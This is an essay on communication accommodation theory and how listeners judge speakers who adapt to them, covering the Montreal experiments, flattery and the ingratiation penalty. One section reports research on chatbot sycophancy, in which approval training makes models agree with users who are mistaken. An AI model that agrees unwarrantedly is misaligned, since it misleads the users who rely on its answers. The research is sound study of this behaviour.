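# Attributed motives and the ingratiation penalty: how people judge speakers and chatbots that adapt to them

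## Why the listener's guess about motive matters

Communication accommodation theory describes how people adjust their speech to their listener and how the listener interprets the adjustment. The social psychologist Howard Giles began it in the early 1970s to explain shifts in accent and language. It has since expanded to cover gesture, dress and how people manage whole conversations.

In *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech*, Giles uses a job interview as an everyday example of how people adjust their speech to a listener. The candidate has a less prestigious accent than the interviewer. If he moves his accent toward the interviewer's, that is convergence, which means changing one's language, accent or style to be more like the listener's. If he keeps talking as he always does, that is maintenance. If he broadens his own accent, widening the gap between them, that is divergence. Welsh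 learners in a language laboratory diverged in this way when an English-sounding speaker told them that Welsh was dying.

Besides accent, people converge on speech rate, loudness, pauses, length of turns, nodding, posture and other behaviors, according to Giles, Coupland and Coupland in *Communication, context, and consequence*. Listeners often read meaning into maintenance, when a speaker does not adapt. According to Giles and Ogay (2007) in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, such a speaker seems not to value the listener's approval.

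### Similarity and liking

The theory's first prediction came from research on similarity and attraction. The more similar one person becomes to another, the more likely the other is to like them. People can fairly easily make their speech more like someone else's, so this convergence should make them better liked, and the people who most need approval should converge the most.

Much of the evidence suggests that people respond well to speakers who match how they talk. Giles and colleagues report that interviewers found candidates more socially attractive when the candidates matched the interviewers' speech rate and response speed. In another study, people were more willing to help when the man asking spoke at their own pace.

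The interview case is harder to interpret, though, because the candidate is also moving toward a prestigious accent. Giles describes an experiment in which one woman took a questionnaire about inflation round a lower-middle-class housing estate near London. She used the same words at every door, but spoke to half the housewives in a standard BBC-type accent and to the rest in mild Cockney. The housewives wrote 49% more when she used the standard accent. A candidate who converges upward may therefore benefit from the accent itself, whether or not it makes him sound more like the listener.

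A bigger problem with explaining listeners' reactions by similarity alone is that their reactions to the same shift in speech also depend on why they think the speaker made it. In the first accommodation experiment, run in Montreal in 1973, listeners knew that the speaker had chosen his language freely, which they seldom know in ordinary life.

Giles therefore added attribution theory, the study of how people explain one another's behaviour. He borrowed an example from the psychologist Fritz Heider, in which someone watching a man row across a stream judges him by his skill, his effort, and the wind and current. Listeners likewise judge a speaker by ability, effort and outside pressure. A follow-up experiment in 1976 supported the idea. Listeners responded more warmly to convergence when they attributed it to a wish to break down cultural barriers than when they attributed it to the situation.

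An American friend of Giles's moved to Montreal and kept his US licence plates. French-speaking garage attendants were kind about his lack of French. When he had to switch to Quebec plates, the same attendants assumed he was an English Canadian. Although he spoke no differently, they now took his English as an insult because they saw a different reason for it.

The attributed motive is what the listener believes lay behind the speaker's choice, which may differ from the speaker's actual motive. Giles and Ogay describe a norm in Spain that reserved Catalan for conversation among Catalans, so when Castilian speakers tried to speak Catalan, Catalans often answered in Castilian. The Catalans were converging on the Castilian speakers' language, but they were doing it to keep those speakers out, and the Castilian speakers felt excluded. Motive also complicates measurement, because, as Fowler, Gasiorek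 and Giles (2025) point out in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, nobody can label a behaviour as a particular accommodative strategy without inferring why it occurred.

### One shift, three readings

Take the candidate again, and suppose that the interviewer notices his accent moving toward hers.

A listener may decide that a speaker who changes his accent is trying to make himself easier to follow. If he visibly struggles with the new accent but keeps going, she is likely to give him more credit than if it came easily. Giving a speaker more credit for an act because it was difficult or required sacrifice is called augmentation.

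Or she may remember that the firm told every applicant to speak standard English. Then his accent is weak evidence of goodwill, since he would have had to shift anyway. Giving a speaker's goodwill less credit because another cause could explain the act is called discounting. The same reasoning applies to physical events. Wet grass in the morning suggests that the sprinkler ran, but news of overnight rain makes that less certain, even though both may have happened. Similarly, the candidate may be both friendly and under instruction. The instruction weakens his accent as evidence of friendliness but doesn't show that he is unfriendly.

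The listener may instead conclude that the speaker is adapting to her because he wants the job. This is ingratiation, which means trying to be liked for one's own advantage through flattery, agreement or favours. Like outside pressure, it leads to discounting, because self-interest explains the shift as well as kindness does. But ingratiation may also give her a reason to dislike him, whereas outside pressure only removes a reason to like him. The resulting loss of liking or trust is the ingratiation penalty. Effort doesn't reliably protect him from it, since an hour spent working on his accent may only show how much he wants the salary.

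The theory holds that people converge largely because they want approval, so a listener who suspects approval-seeking will often be right. Yet people usually like convergence, which means that wanting to be liked cannot be enough to bring on the penalty. The listener presumably has to see some further advantage behind it, or some falseness. Giles and Ogay give examples of convergence going wrong. Students may find a professor's casual talk condescending, and a professor may take a student's convergence for forwardness. But these examples are imagined, and the 1976 experiment compared goodwill with pressure, so research on flattery provides better evidence about ingratiation itself.

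### Sounding alike and agreeing

The discussion so far has been about how people talk, but speakers can also adapt by adopting or endorsing the listener's opinion. Style mirroring means moving closer to the listener's way of speaking, such as their wording, register or tone. Stance agreement means taking the listener's side on the issue, in whatever style.

Speakers can adapt their language to a listener while the content of what they say does the opposite. Giles recalls French Canadian shoppers in Montreal who snubbed English-speaking shop assistants by asking them, in fluent English, for a French-speaking one. In the same essay, he mentions laughing at other people's tasteless jokes and "agreeing with their dubious statements" as non-linguistic parallels to accommodation. The distinction between language and content has not always been so firm, and a 1991 list of things people converge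 on includes expressions of solidarity and opinion. Still, the classic experiments were about language and accent, while most research on chatbots is about agreement, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

Chatbots mirror the style of the people they talk with. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured this in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. Her score is the probability that a reply contains a feature when the previous message contained it, minus the probability that replies contain it anyway, so zero means no adaptation. For English function words (pronouns, articles, negations and the like), ChatGPT scored .068 and its users .035. For common nouns, ChatGPT scored .442 and its users .141, while people talking with other people scored between .103 and .132. The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

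This mirroring does not seem to come from training for approval. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models fill in turns of existing dialogues. Versions trained only to predict text generally mirrored style more than versions tuned to follow instructions, although the tuned versions repeated proper nouns more. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human ratings. But it suggests that the process that makes a chatbot more agreeable can also make it mimic less.

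Agreement and function-word matching also differ in how easily a user notices them. People match function words largely without awareness, and a user who doesn't notice the matching has no reason to guess at a motive. Agreement is easy to notice, as was the choice between French and English in Montreal.

### How training for approval can produce agreement

Approval training uses human ratings or preferences to make a model more likely to give responses people like. Usually, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the preference or reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. If the people choosing tend to prefer answers that take the user's side, those answers score higher, and training makes the chatbot agree more often without anyone instructing it to.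 Researchers call unwarranted agreement sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. They compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices, on 23 features to see which features predicted the chosen answer. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the most predictive. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

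A small lean can grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how, using a standard idealised description of the process:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 20% of its answers, and those answers score one point higher than corrections. Training raises that share to about 40% when β is 1 and about 65% when β is 2. If corrections score higher, training lowers the share instead. If the model never agreed with mistaken users before training, the share stays at zero.

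It matters a great deal how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and correction scored higher for the rest.

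*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study of the human choices themselves, makes the preference for agreeable answers seem weaker still. It separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. In the HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it.

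Chatbots' agreement also has sources other than human approval. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points across 14 models, with no further training. A user who thinks "it agrees because people rewarded it for agreeing" has identified a real cause, but its strength varies a good deal and it leaves some of the behaviour unexplained.

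### Whether a trained model has a motive

It is unclear what motive a user should attribute to a chatbot's agreement. Training on people's approval resembles outside pressure, because the model did not choose its training and the developers' scoring shaped its behavior. It also resembles ingratiation, because the training keeps whatever people liked, although ingratiation requires someone who wants something.

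Several authors think the word "sycophant" does not fit language models. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, contrast the human sycophant, who seeks an advantage, with a system whose agreement comes from its data, objectives and design. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) goes further and would reserve the word for humans, arguing that language models have no interests. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) warns that the label encourages people to see an intention to deceive and to look for remedies suited to human psychology.

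A flat denial that chatbots have motives is harder to defend than a more guarded position. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency people ascribe to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things, because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world, this would not show that the model does so intentionally. The question therefore remains open, and the burden of proof is on those who see a motive.

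Having something to gain distinguishes people from models better than deliberateness does. Giles thought that people often converge without knowing it, and they can still be seeking approval when they do. With a chatbot, the company that sells it obviously benefits, so a user may attribute the motive to the company rather than the model.

Users' reactions depend more on the motive they attribute to a chatbot than on its real one, as the man with the Quebec plates found. A user who thinks training pressured the chatbot to agree will probably give it little credit for agreeing, but won't hold it against the chatbot either. One who thinks it is trying to ingratiate itself will probably like or trust it less. A user who sees no motive has none to credit or blame, but still has a reason for doubt, because if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the user was right, its agreement is poor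 evidence that they are.

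## The Montreal experiments on effort and outside pressure

The idea that listeners reward effort comes from an experiment by Giles, Taylor and Bourhis (1973), reported in *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language*. Eighty bilingual English Canadians individually listened to a tape of a French Canadian man describing a picture, and sketched the picture while he talked.

The researchers divided the listeners into four groups and played each group a different version of the description, in French, fluent English, halting English, or "mix-mix", a blend of the two languages. The same man recorded all four versions, so no group could like its speaker more just because he had a nicer voice. All the listeners knew he was free to choose his language.

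After sketching, the listeners rated the man and his performance. Each listener then recorded a description of a second picture for him to draw later. Because the listeners were bilingual, they too could choose which language to use, and could either describe the picture in English or make the effort to speak French to him.

Giles and colleagues predicted that the more effort a listener thought the man had put into accommodating, the more favourably the listener would rate him and the more effort the listener would put into accommodating him in return. They report that the ratings and the recordings confirmed both predictions.

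Their abstract doesn't include average ratings for the four versions, the number of replies in French, or the scale used to measure effort. Giles, Mulac and colleagues later summarised the result in the same general terms in *Speech Accommodation Theory*, writing that the more effort listeners perceived, the better they thought of the speaker. If listeners thought the halting English took more effort than the fluent English, they should have rated the halting version higher, but this is a prediction from the general result, not a reported ranking of the four tapes.

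The researchers noted different types of accommodation in the replies, beyond the choice between French and English. In *The "Dark Side" of CAT* (communication accommodation theory), Giles (2016) cites the experiment when he explains how people who can't manage a listener's language make up for it. They may, for example, apologise for the difficulty or pay more attention to the social side of the conversation.

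The experimenters chose which tape each of the four groups heard, so comparing the groups can show that the choice of language affected the ratings. The comparison is weaker evidence that perceived effort was the reason, because listeners judged the man's effort themselves, and someone who liked him for another reason may well have rated his effort generously too.

### Why halting English can earn more

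A fluent bilingual gives up very little by switching to English, but someone who has to search for words gives up time and some dignity, and risks sounding less intelligent than he is. People who don't much care about the listener usually won't make that effort, so most speakers who make it do care about the listener.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that half the French Canadians who might have made the tape feel friendly toward English Canadians and half are indifferent. When English comes easily, 90% of the friendly speakers use it, and so do 60% of the indifferent ones. When English is a struggle, 60% of the friendly speakers still use it but only 10% of the indifferent ones do. A listener who hears easy English should then put the chance that the speaker is friendly at 60%. Halting English should raise it to about 86%. The rule behind these figures is:

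odds that he is friendly, after hearing him = odds before × (share of friendly speakers who would do this ÷ share of indifferent speakers who would do this)

The fraction in brackets is 1.5 for easy English and 6 for halting English. Effort counts in a speaker's favor here because it deters indifferent people much more than friendly ones.

The same numbers apply to the speaker who sticks to French. If English would have been easy for him, the chance that he is friendly drops to 20%. If it would have been hard, the chance is about 31%, so a listener has reason to be more forgiving.

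Relief may also explain some of the listeners' warmth toward the English tapes, since English was presumably the easier language for them to draw from. But relief would not favour halting English over fluent English, because halting speech is harder to follow, so the comparison between those two tapes is the most informative one in the experiment.

Even that comparison has another possible explanation. Giles and Ogay cite 1981 work on foreign language learners, which found that listeners often distrust someone who speaks their language like a native and may see the fluency as controlling. Listeners might therefore judge a halting speaker more favorably because the fluent one makes them uneasy, rather than because they value the halting speaker's effort.

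Speakers can also fake difficulty. In a 2005 review, Giles, Ogay and Cindy Gallois describe bilinguals who exaggerate an accent or pretend to search for words to remind the listener that they are foreign, so that the listener will blame any breach of manners on that and not on rudeness. A listener who knew this would have to give halting speech less weight.

Speakers get no credit for real effort if listeners don't see it as made for them. Hotel staff in Singapore used "educated" English to make a good impression on guests, but Giles reports that guests were often irritated and sometimes took the formality for coolness. A study of West Indian immigrants in a British city, described in a 1991 review by Giles and colleagues, found that the immigrants thought they were converging on the way local white people spoke, and in recordings they sounded indistinguishable from them. But the white residents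 were trying to lose that working-class accent themselves, so they didn't hear the immigrants as moving toward them.

### When someone else chose the language

The 1973 listeners knew that the speaker was free to choose which language to speak. Simard, Taylor and Giles (1976), in *Attribution Processes and Interpersonal Accommodation in a Bilingual Setting*, varied what listeners knew. They also reversed the groups, so that French Canadians listened to English Canadians who spoke to them in French or English. The researchers set out to show that people may neither like a speaker who uses their language nor adapt in return.

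Some listeners knew nothing about the speaker's ability in French. Others learned that the speaker was under outside pressure to use French or English. The rest knew that the speaker could speak French. With two languages, this makes six situations, and attribution theory gives a prediction for each:

| What the listener knew | Speaker uses French | Speaker uses English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the speaker's ability | Credit, since the speaker apparently chose French | Unclear, since the speaker may know no French |
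| The speaker was under outside pressure | Less credit | Less blame |
| The speaker could speak French | Credit, much as with no information | Most blame, since the speaker could have used French |

Being told whether the speaker can speak French should matter far more in the English column than in the French one, because listeners who hear French already know the answer. When the speaker uses English, this information changes how listeners interpret it.

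In their abstract, Simard and colleagues conclude that the original accommodation model could not account for language choice in every context and needed to include how listeners explain the speaker's behaviour. The abstract does not give separate ratings for the six situations. The researchers' later reviews give some of the missing results, but without figures.

For French under pressure, they give the result already described, that listeners warmed less to it.

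Drawing on the experiment, Giles and Ogay say that listeners could excuse a speaker for using English if the speaker did not know their language and had just suffered a bereavement. In their review with Gallois, they state the general rule that people judge unwelcome behaviour less harshly when they attribute it to circumstances rather than to the person.

These reviews don't report how much worse listeners thought of an English speaker who was known to speak French. That ought to be the harshest judgement in the table. The Quebec number plates in Giles's anecdote had much the same effect, but this was only one man's experience at a few garages.

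In his 2016 chapter, Giles cites the 1976 experiment to support the point that people who don't speak a language are likely to seem unaccommodating, however willing they are. Together with the earlier review, this suggests that listeners can notice that a speaker hasn't adapted without holding it against them. An experiment that measured only how accommodating the speaker seemed would miss whether listeners held it against them.

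### Lost credit and active dislike

If a listener discounts convergence because the speaker was under pressure, their opinion of the speaker should not change. But pressure could also make the listener think worse of the speaker than if the speaker had not converged.

In the invented example, pressure only removes the evidence of friendliness. If an employer orders everyone to speak English, friendly and indifferent speakers both comply, so the fraction in the rule becomes 1 and the chance that the speaker is friendly stays at its initial 50%. It would fall below 50% only if the listener had a reason to think that unfriendly people are more likely to comply than friendly ones.

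Simard and colleagues' report fits the milder effect, in which listeners end up neutral rather than hostile. They write that using the other's language "may not necessarily lead to positive evaluation", which claims only that liking may not follow. The reviews report weaker warmth, but this doesn't settle the matter, because warmth would be weaker whether listeners ended up neutral or hostile.

The design did allow a better test, because speakers of both languages could be under pressure. One could compare a speaker pressured into French with one pressured into English. If listeners rated the two alike, pressure had removed the credit for speaking French. If they rated the French speaker lower, they disliked the forced convergence itself. Without separate ratings for the two speakers, the experiment supports the claim that pressure removed the credit but doesn't show that listeners disliked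 forced convergence.

Speakers who adapt under outside pressure can still get some credit for it. Emperor Hirohito had never addressed his subjects before the end of the Pacific War. After the defeat, he toured the countryside for eight years and talked to them in a gentle, informal style, often seemingly to excess. He had obvious outside reasons to sound humble, yet Giles and Ogay report overwhelming approval, which they attribute to a sense of camaraderie and shared hardship. Perhaps people thought that the defeat had forced him to respond somehow, but that he had chosen to respond this way. Listeners in an experiment who learn only that "the speaker was under pressure" don't have enough detail to make that distinction.

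Outside pressure is also far more common than it appears from the two experiments. In their 1991 review, Giles and colleagues mention a role-playing study in a bilingual industrial setting in Quebec, in which foremen converged more to managers than to workers, and managers converged more to the managers above them. In Taiwan, salespeople converged on their customers' language more than customers did on theirs. The reviewers accept that practical goals sometimes explain convergence better than a wish for approval does. A manager doesn't need a researcher to tell her that her foreman is under pressure to switch languages for her, because most of that pressure comes from her.

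### How far the results reach

The eighty listeners were split into four groups, with about twenty in each if the groups were equal. Comparing two groups of twenty gives the conventional 80% chance of finding a difference only if the difference is large, roughly nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Giles and colleagues did find support for their predictions, but positive results from small studies tend to overstate the size of an effect. The study could also easily have missed a subtle difference, such as one between mix-mix and fluent English.

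There was also only one speaker. Recording the same man four times keeps his voice constant across the groups, but it also ties the results to him. His halting English may have sounded charming, while another man's might have sounded sullen. It would take more speakers, rather than more listeners, to help settle this.

The taped setup was also artificial, since the listeners couldn't interrupt the man or ask him to repeat himself, and they had no history with him. The experimenters told them about his freedom to choose, just as the 1976 experimenters told participants about pressure and ability, so both experiments test how people use information about a speaker's reasons once they have it.

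Quebec's politics complicate the comparison between the experiments. In 1973 a French Canadian moved toward English, the more prestigious language, while in 1976 English Canadians moved toward French. Giles and Ogay describe a widespread norm that people converge on the language of whoever speaks the prestige variety. Under such a norm, people expect a French Canadian to speak English, but it is less usual for an English Canadian to speak French. Listeners should therefore infer more about a speaker from the second choice, and there is some sign that they do. Giles and colleagues cite a comparison of Montreal with Quebec City by Genesee and Bourhis, who showed that converging toward a less prestigious minority can sometimes bring a good deal of social approval.

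Comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because the listeners, the speakers and the standing of the languages also differed.

Their listeners also lived in Quebec before Bill 101, the Charter of the French Language, which the province passed in August 1977. The relative standing of its two language groups then shifted. *Language planning and French-English bilingual communication* describes Bourhis's later field studies of how people behaved on Montreal's streets, which ran from 1977 to 1997. In the last of them, a Black or white woman stopped 482 pedestrians at random and asked for directions in English or French. Both French and English speakers overwhelmingly answered in the language she had used.

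The street studies are more natural than the tapes, but they measure behavior and include no ratings of goodwill. They may even suggest that the 1976 result would be different now. If nearly everybody switches languages for a stranger who needs directions, switching is ordinary politeness and only weak evidence of how any one person feels toward the other group, while refusing to switch would be much stronger evidence.

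Hostility between groups can also reverse the ratings. Giles cites a 1976 study in which people in a competitive situation judged divergence from a member of the other group more favourably than convergence. He also cites evidence that people tend to attribute worse motives to outsiders than to members of their own group, and that they take the same criticism less defensively from an insider. The Montreal listeners were judging someone from the other language group, so they may have been less charitable from the start than they would have been toward a member of their own. An effect of pressure found between groups might be weaker between friends.

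### Motives for failing to adapt

Most later research on inferred motive has looked at people who adapt badly. Underaccommodation is adjusting less than the listener needs or wants, such as by using jargon the listener doesn't know. Overaccommodation is adjusting too much, and the usual example is slow, simple, sing-song talk to a healthy older adult. Whether a behaviour counts as either depends on the listener. An active older woman may find it demeaning to be called "dear", while a frail one may find it kind.

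The communication researcher Jessica Gasiorek has done much of this work. In a 2012 study with Giles, which he summarises in his 2016 chapter, she found that 90% of the cases of poorly adjusted communication college students reported were underaccommodation. According to Giles, a consistent finding in this research is that people judge a poorly adjusted speaker less harshly when they think the speaker didn't mean it, or meant well and did it clumsily, and more harshly when they think the speaker wanted to hurt them or show superiority.

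In 2015 Gasiorek and Giles suggested that inferred motive works as a lens, so that the same words seem less well adapted when the listener thinks they are worse meant. On the older view, the listener first notices how well the speaker has adapted and then asks why. If Gasiorek and Giles are right, listeners' reports can't cleanly measure how much a speaker adapted.

Listeners' guesses about a speaker's motive also affect how they respond. In a 2013 study, Gasiorek found that people who attributed a negative motive to an underaccommodating speaker were more likely to end the conversation or show displeasure without words. They were less likely to ignore the problem or play along.

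Much of this evidence comes from memory, and a person who recalls an infuriating conversation may decide afterwards, because of their irritation, that the other party was malicious. One of Gasiorek's studies from 2015 partly addresses this problem. She instructed some participants to take the other person's perspective while they recalled a difficult conversation, and they rated the communication as more accommodating than people without that instruction did. Participants who found it easier to see the other side also inferred kinder motives. The instruction's effect on the ratings is experimental evidence, although Giles warns that it comes from a single study.

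*The Effects of Accumulated Underaccommodation on Perceptions of Underaccommodative Communication and Speakers* reports a laboratory study in which 179 people completed three map tasks, following directions that left out information they needed. As the poor directions accumulated, participants inferred less positive motives for the speaker's communication. The motives they inferred on each task affected their overall evaluations of the speaker and the communication, both directly and indirectly.

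One would expect this from people who reason sensibly about causes. Anyone can forget to mention a turning once. Suppose careless speakers are twice as likely as careful ones to leave out something important, and a listener starts out thinking the speaker is equally likely to be either. After one bad set of directions, the chance that the speaker is careless is 67%. After two it is 80%, and after three it is 89%, even though the third set is no worse than the first. These numbers are invented and hold only if the lapses are independent, but they show how a run of small failures can turn a listener against a speaker when any one of them alone would not.

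The map study is stronger evidence than the recalled conversations because everyone dealt with the same kind of problem as it happened. But its participants still formed their own views of the speaker's motive, as the 1973 listeners did of effort. Someone who was simply fed up by the third map could have rated the speaker lower on motive and on everything else.

This research also doesn't directly address suspicious adaptation, because the map speaker did too little for the listener, while a flatterer does a great deal. Repetition made people less charitable about neglect, but these studies were not designed to test whether it also makes them less charitable about being agreed with, or whether they simply get used to it.

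### Motive in the 2025 questionnaire

If motive matters so much to the theory, researchers need to measure it separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Fowler and colleagues tried to develop a standard questionnaire for the field, but motive did not remain a separate component of it.

The researchers gathered about 500 questions from earlier studies and cut them to 90 in ten categories, including the speaker's apparent motives and intentions, the management of social distance, and whether the speaker had adjusted appropriately. They then asked 416 people in the United States to describe how someone they knew generally talked to them. Depending on the version, this was an instructor, a health professional, a supervisor, a friend or an older relative.

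The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together as a theory predicts. They merged categories that correlated above .95, meaning that people who scored a speaker high on one almost always scored the speaker high on the other. Motive and social distance both became part of a single scale of perceived accommodation, which includes the items "Had good intentions", "Spoke at a speed that was appropriate" and "Made a real effort to bridge the gap/differences between us".

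"Had good intentions" was one of the better questions on the scale. A question's loading measures how closely it follows the scale as a whole, with a maximum of about 1. The loading for this question was .85 in the first study. It was .76 in a second study, in which 398 people described a single conversation, and .69 in a third, in which 356 people reported on their own behaviour. The loading for the question about effort fell further, from .80 to .75 and then .54. People evidently see trying to bridge a gap as somewhat less closely linked to accommodating when they describe themselves.

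The merger could support the lens idea. If people can't judge whether a speaker adapted well without judging whether the speaker meant well, their answers to the two sets of questions should correlate. But a general liking for the speaker would have the same effect. Someone with a kind supervisor will probably tick "considerate", "helpful" and "good intentions" without considering each separately.

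The choice of speakers matters too. Most people know their friends, relatives and doctors fairly well, and in those relationships people who talk considerately usually mean well. A smooth insurance salesman might score high on adjusting his speech and low on intentions, but the study had no version about salesmen. The correlation above .95 came from ratings of familiar people, so it may not hold for a stranger with something to sell, or for a machine.

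A researcher who wants to know whether a suspected motive lowers perceived accommodation can't use the full merged scale as the outcome, because the scale already includes a question about intentions. Some of the effect would then appear by definition. It would be safer to ask about motive separately and to remove questions that mention it from the outcome.

Fowler and colleagues do measure convergence separately, with a two-question scale. Respondents rate whether the speaker "adopted similar ways of speaking" and whether the speaker "tried to match my style of communication". The first wording is close to neutral, but "tried" in the second assumes a purpose. A respondent who thought the speaker's accent had shifted unintentionally could agree with the first and reject the second.

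### Converging to keep someone at a distance

A speaker who converges under outside pressure may or may not be friendly. Some converging speakers are plainly unfriendly, and mockery is the clearest case. A boy who repeats a classmate's sentence in her accent to belittle her may match her speech very closely, but she will not like him for it. Giles uses such mocking imitation as an example of speech that is linguistically convergent and psychologically divergent.

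This distinction between linguistic and psychological accommodation dates from 1982. It also covers cases where people's speech diverges while they are trying to get closer. Men who are attracted to a woman often lower their voices, and women who are attracted to a man often raise theirs, so their pitches move apart. In other cases, people change their speech to distance themselves. When a French-speaking Belgian made a threatening remark to Flemish students in English, the neutral language they had agreed on, some of the students switched to Flemish.

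A speaker who imitates his listeners' accent to mock them is judged worse than if he had kept his own, because the imitation is insulting. Outside pressure hasn't been shown to have this effect. A speaker who converges under pressure may simply gain nothing by it.

A speaker can also rebuke someone by converging too far, without parodying them. Giles and colleagues imagine meeting an old school friend who speaks a less prestigious dialect and teases you for becoming aloof. You might reply in a dialect even broader than the friend's, to show that you are the more loyal local.

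The Catalans in Woolard's research kept their distance more quietly, by answering Castilian speakers in Castilian. Giles classes this with mocking imitation because the speaker's purpose in both is to mark a boundary. Listeners can usually recognise mimicry by its exaggeration or tone of voice, but to recognise a polite reply in good Castilian as a refusal, they have to know the local rule about who speaks Catalan to whom. A newcomer who had just tried out a first sentence of Catalan could easily have taken the reply for kindness.

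## How flattery is judged by its target and by observers

The Montreal experiments didn't show that listeners dislike a speaker who adapts under outside pressure, but listeners might react worse to one who adapts for selfish reasons. The evidence on selfish motives comes mainly from research on flattery, which draws heavily on *Ingratiation*, a 1964 book by the social psychologist Edward E. Jones.

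*The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters* (Tulips, 1977) quotes and examines Jones's definition of ingratiation as behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target". Jones knew this definition was too broad, because most people want others to like them most of the time. He meant someone who exploits ordinary politeness. Two people in conversation usually help each other avoid embarrassment, and the ingratiator appears to do the same while working toward a later benefit.

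He listed three main tactics: flattering the target, agreeing with the target's opinions, and presenting oneself as attractive or deserving. The experiments below mostly used praise or general niceness rather than agreement.

The Dutch social psychologist Roos Vonk writes in her encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation only if you want something, such as to borrow the friend's car.

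### The ingratiator's dilemma

People have most reason to flatter someone who controls a thing they want, such as a raise or a good grade, but the target and everyone else can usually see that they want it. *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities* (Fisher, 1981) summarizes Jones's position that the more a person depends on the target, the more likely others are to interpret his friendliness as ingratiation, and the more likely it is to backfire. This is the ingratiator's dilemma. The idea is in Jones's 1964 book, though the journalist Emma Betuel dates his definition of the dilemma to 1990.

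Praise is weaker evidence of admiration when the speaker depends on the target, because people who don't admire her then have a reason to praise her too. Suppose half of a manager's staff admire her, and 60% of those admirers would compliment her on a speech. If the others have nothing to gain, perhaps 10% of them would also compliment her, so a compliment raises the chance that the speaker admires her from 50% to 86%. In the week before she decides on raises, perhaps 50% of the others would compliment her, so a compliment raises the chance only to 55%.

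People who want to ingratiate themselves seem to anticipate suspicion. Tulips describes a 1969 experiment by Stires and Jones in which an interviewer was to assign each participant to either a well-paid job as an assistant or a badly paid one as a clerical helper. All participants believed that the interviewer's preference would decide the job, but some believed he knew this and others believed he thought a coin toss would decide. Participants described themselves more modestly when they believed he knew. Tulips's explanation is that an interviewer who knows his power will be on his guard, which makes boasting riskier.

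Modesty can also be a form of flattery. Jones and his colleagues asked low-ranking members of a naval training programme to ingratiate themselves with someone of higher rank. They described themselves less favourably than a comparison group did on the qualities they considered important. Jones thought they were implicitly flattering the superior.

Flatterers can also get round the dilemma by making their praise partly true. James Westphal and Guy Shani, in *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), studied company directors who were about to meet a higher-status colleague. According to the British Psychological Society, the colleagues had a say in appointments to another board, and the directors prepared by thinking about them in ways that made the colleagues easier to like. The University of Michigan reports that people who approached these meetings strategically won more directorships, partly because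 they didn't come across as insincere. A director who has talked himself into liking a colleague may mean every compliment and still want the board seat, so a target who checks only for sincerity will miss the self-interest.

Powerful people may not discount praise as often as the dilemma implies. *Negative Effects of Positive Feedback* sets out competing predictions. Power tends to make people optimistic, attentive to social rewards and inclined to think well of themselves, so they could welcome a subordinate's praise. The amount of ingratiation also matters. *The Curvilinear Effect of Newcomer Ingratiation on Leader–Member Exchange* (Wang, Liden and Liu, 2025) describes a curved relationship between how much newcomers ingratiate themselves and how well they get on with their supervisor, and explains the curve by how supervisors interpret the newcomers' motives.

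A target who wonders about a compliment also has more options than "sincere" and "manipulative". Fisher summarises five conclusions that Jones and Camille Wortman distinguished in 1973, each with its own effect on liking:

| What the target concludes | Effect on liking for the speaker |
|---|---|
| The speaker is trying to manipulate me | Falls below where it started |
| The speaker says nice things to everybody | Little change |
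| The occasion calls for a compliment | Little change |
| The speaker is stretching the truth to be kind | May rise slightly |
| The speaker means it | Rises |

A speaker incurs an ingratiation penalty only if the target concludes that he is manipulative. If she thinks he praises everybody or is only being polite, she discounts the praise but thinks no worse of him. She may like him slightly more even when she knows the praise is untrue, if she thinks he said it to spare her feelings. Knowing that a compliment is insincere therefore isn't enough to predict whether she will resent it.

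### Nice to superiors, nasty to subordinates

*The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) provides the clearest demonstration of a penalty. In its first two experiments, participants judged a person who was likeable toward superiors but dislikeable toward subordinates to be slimy and extremely dislikeable.

Participants found the man slimy when he was kind to his boss and unkind to his subordinates. His kindness must have counted against him in some way, because a man who is rude to everybody is unpleasant but not slimy. Discounting his kindness would leave only the unkindness, which might be enough to explain why participants disliked him, but not why they found him slimy. Averaging the good behaviour with the bad explains less, since it would have led to a middling judgement.

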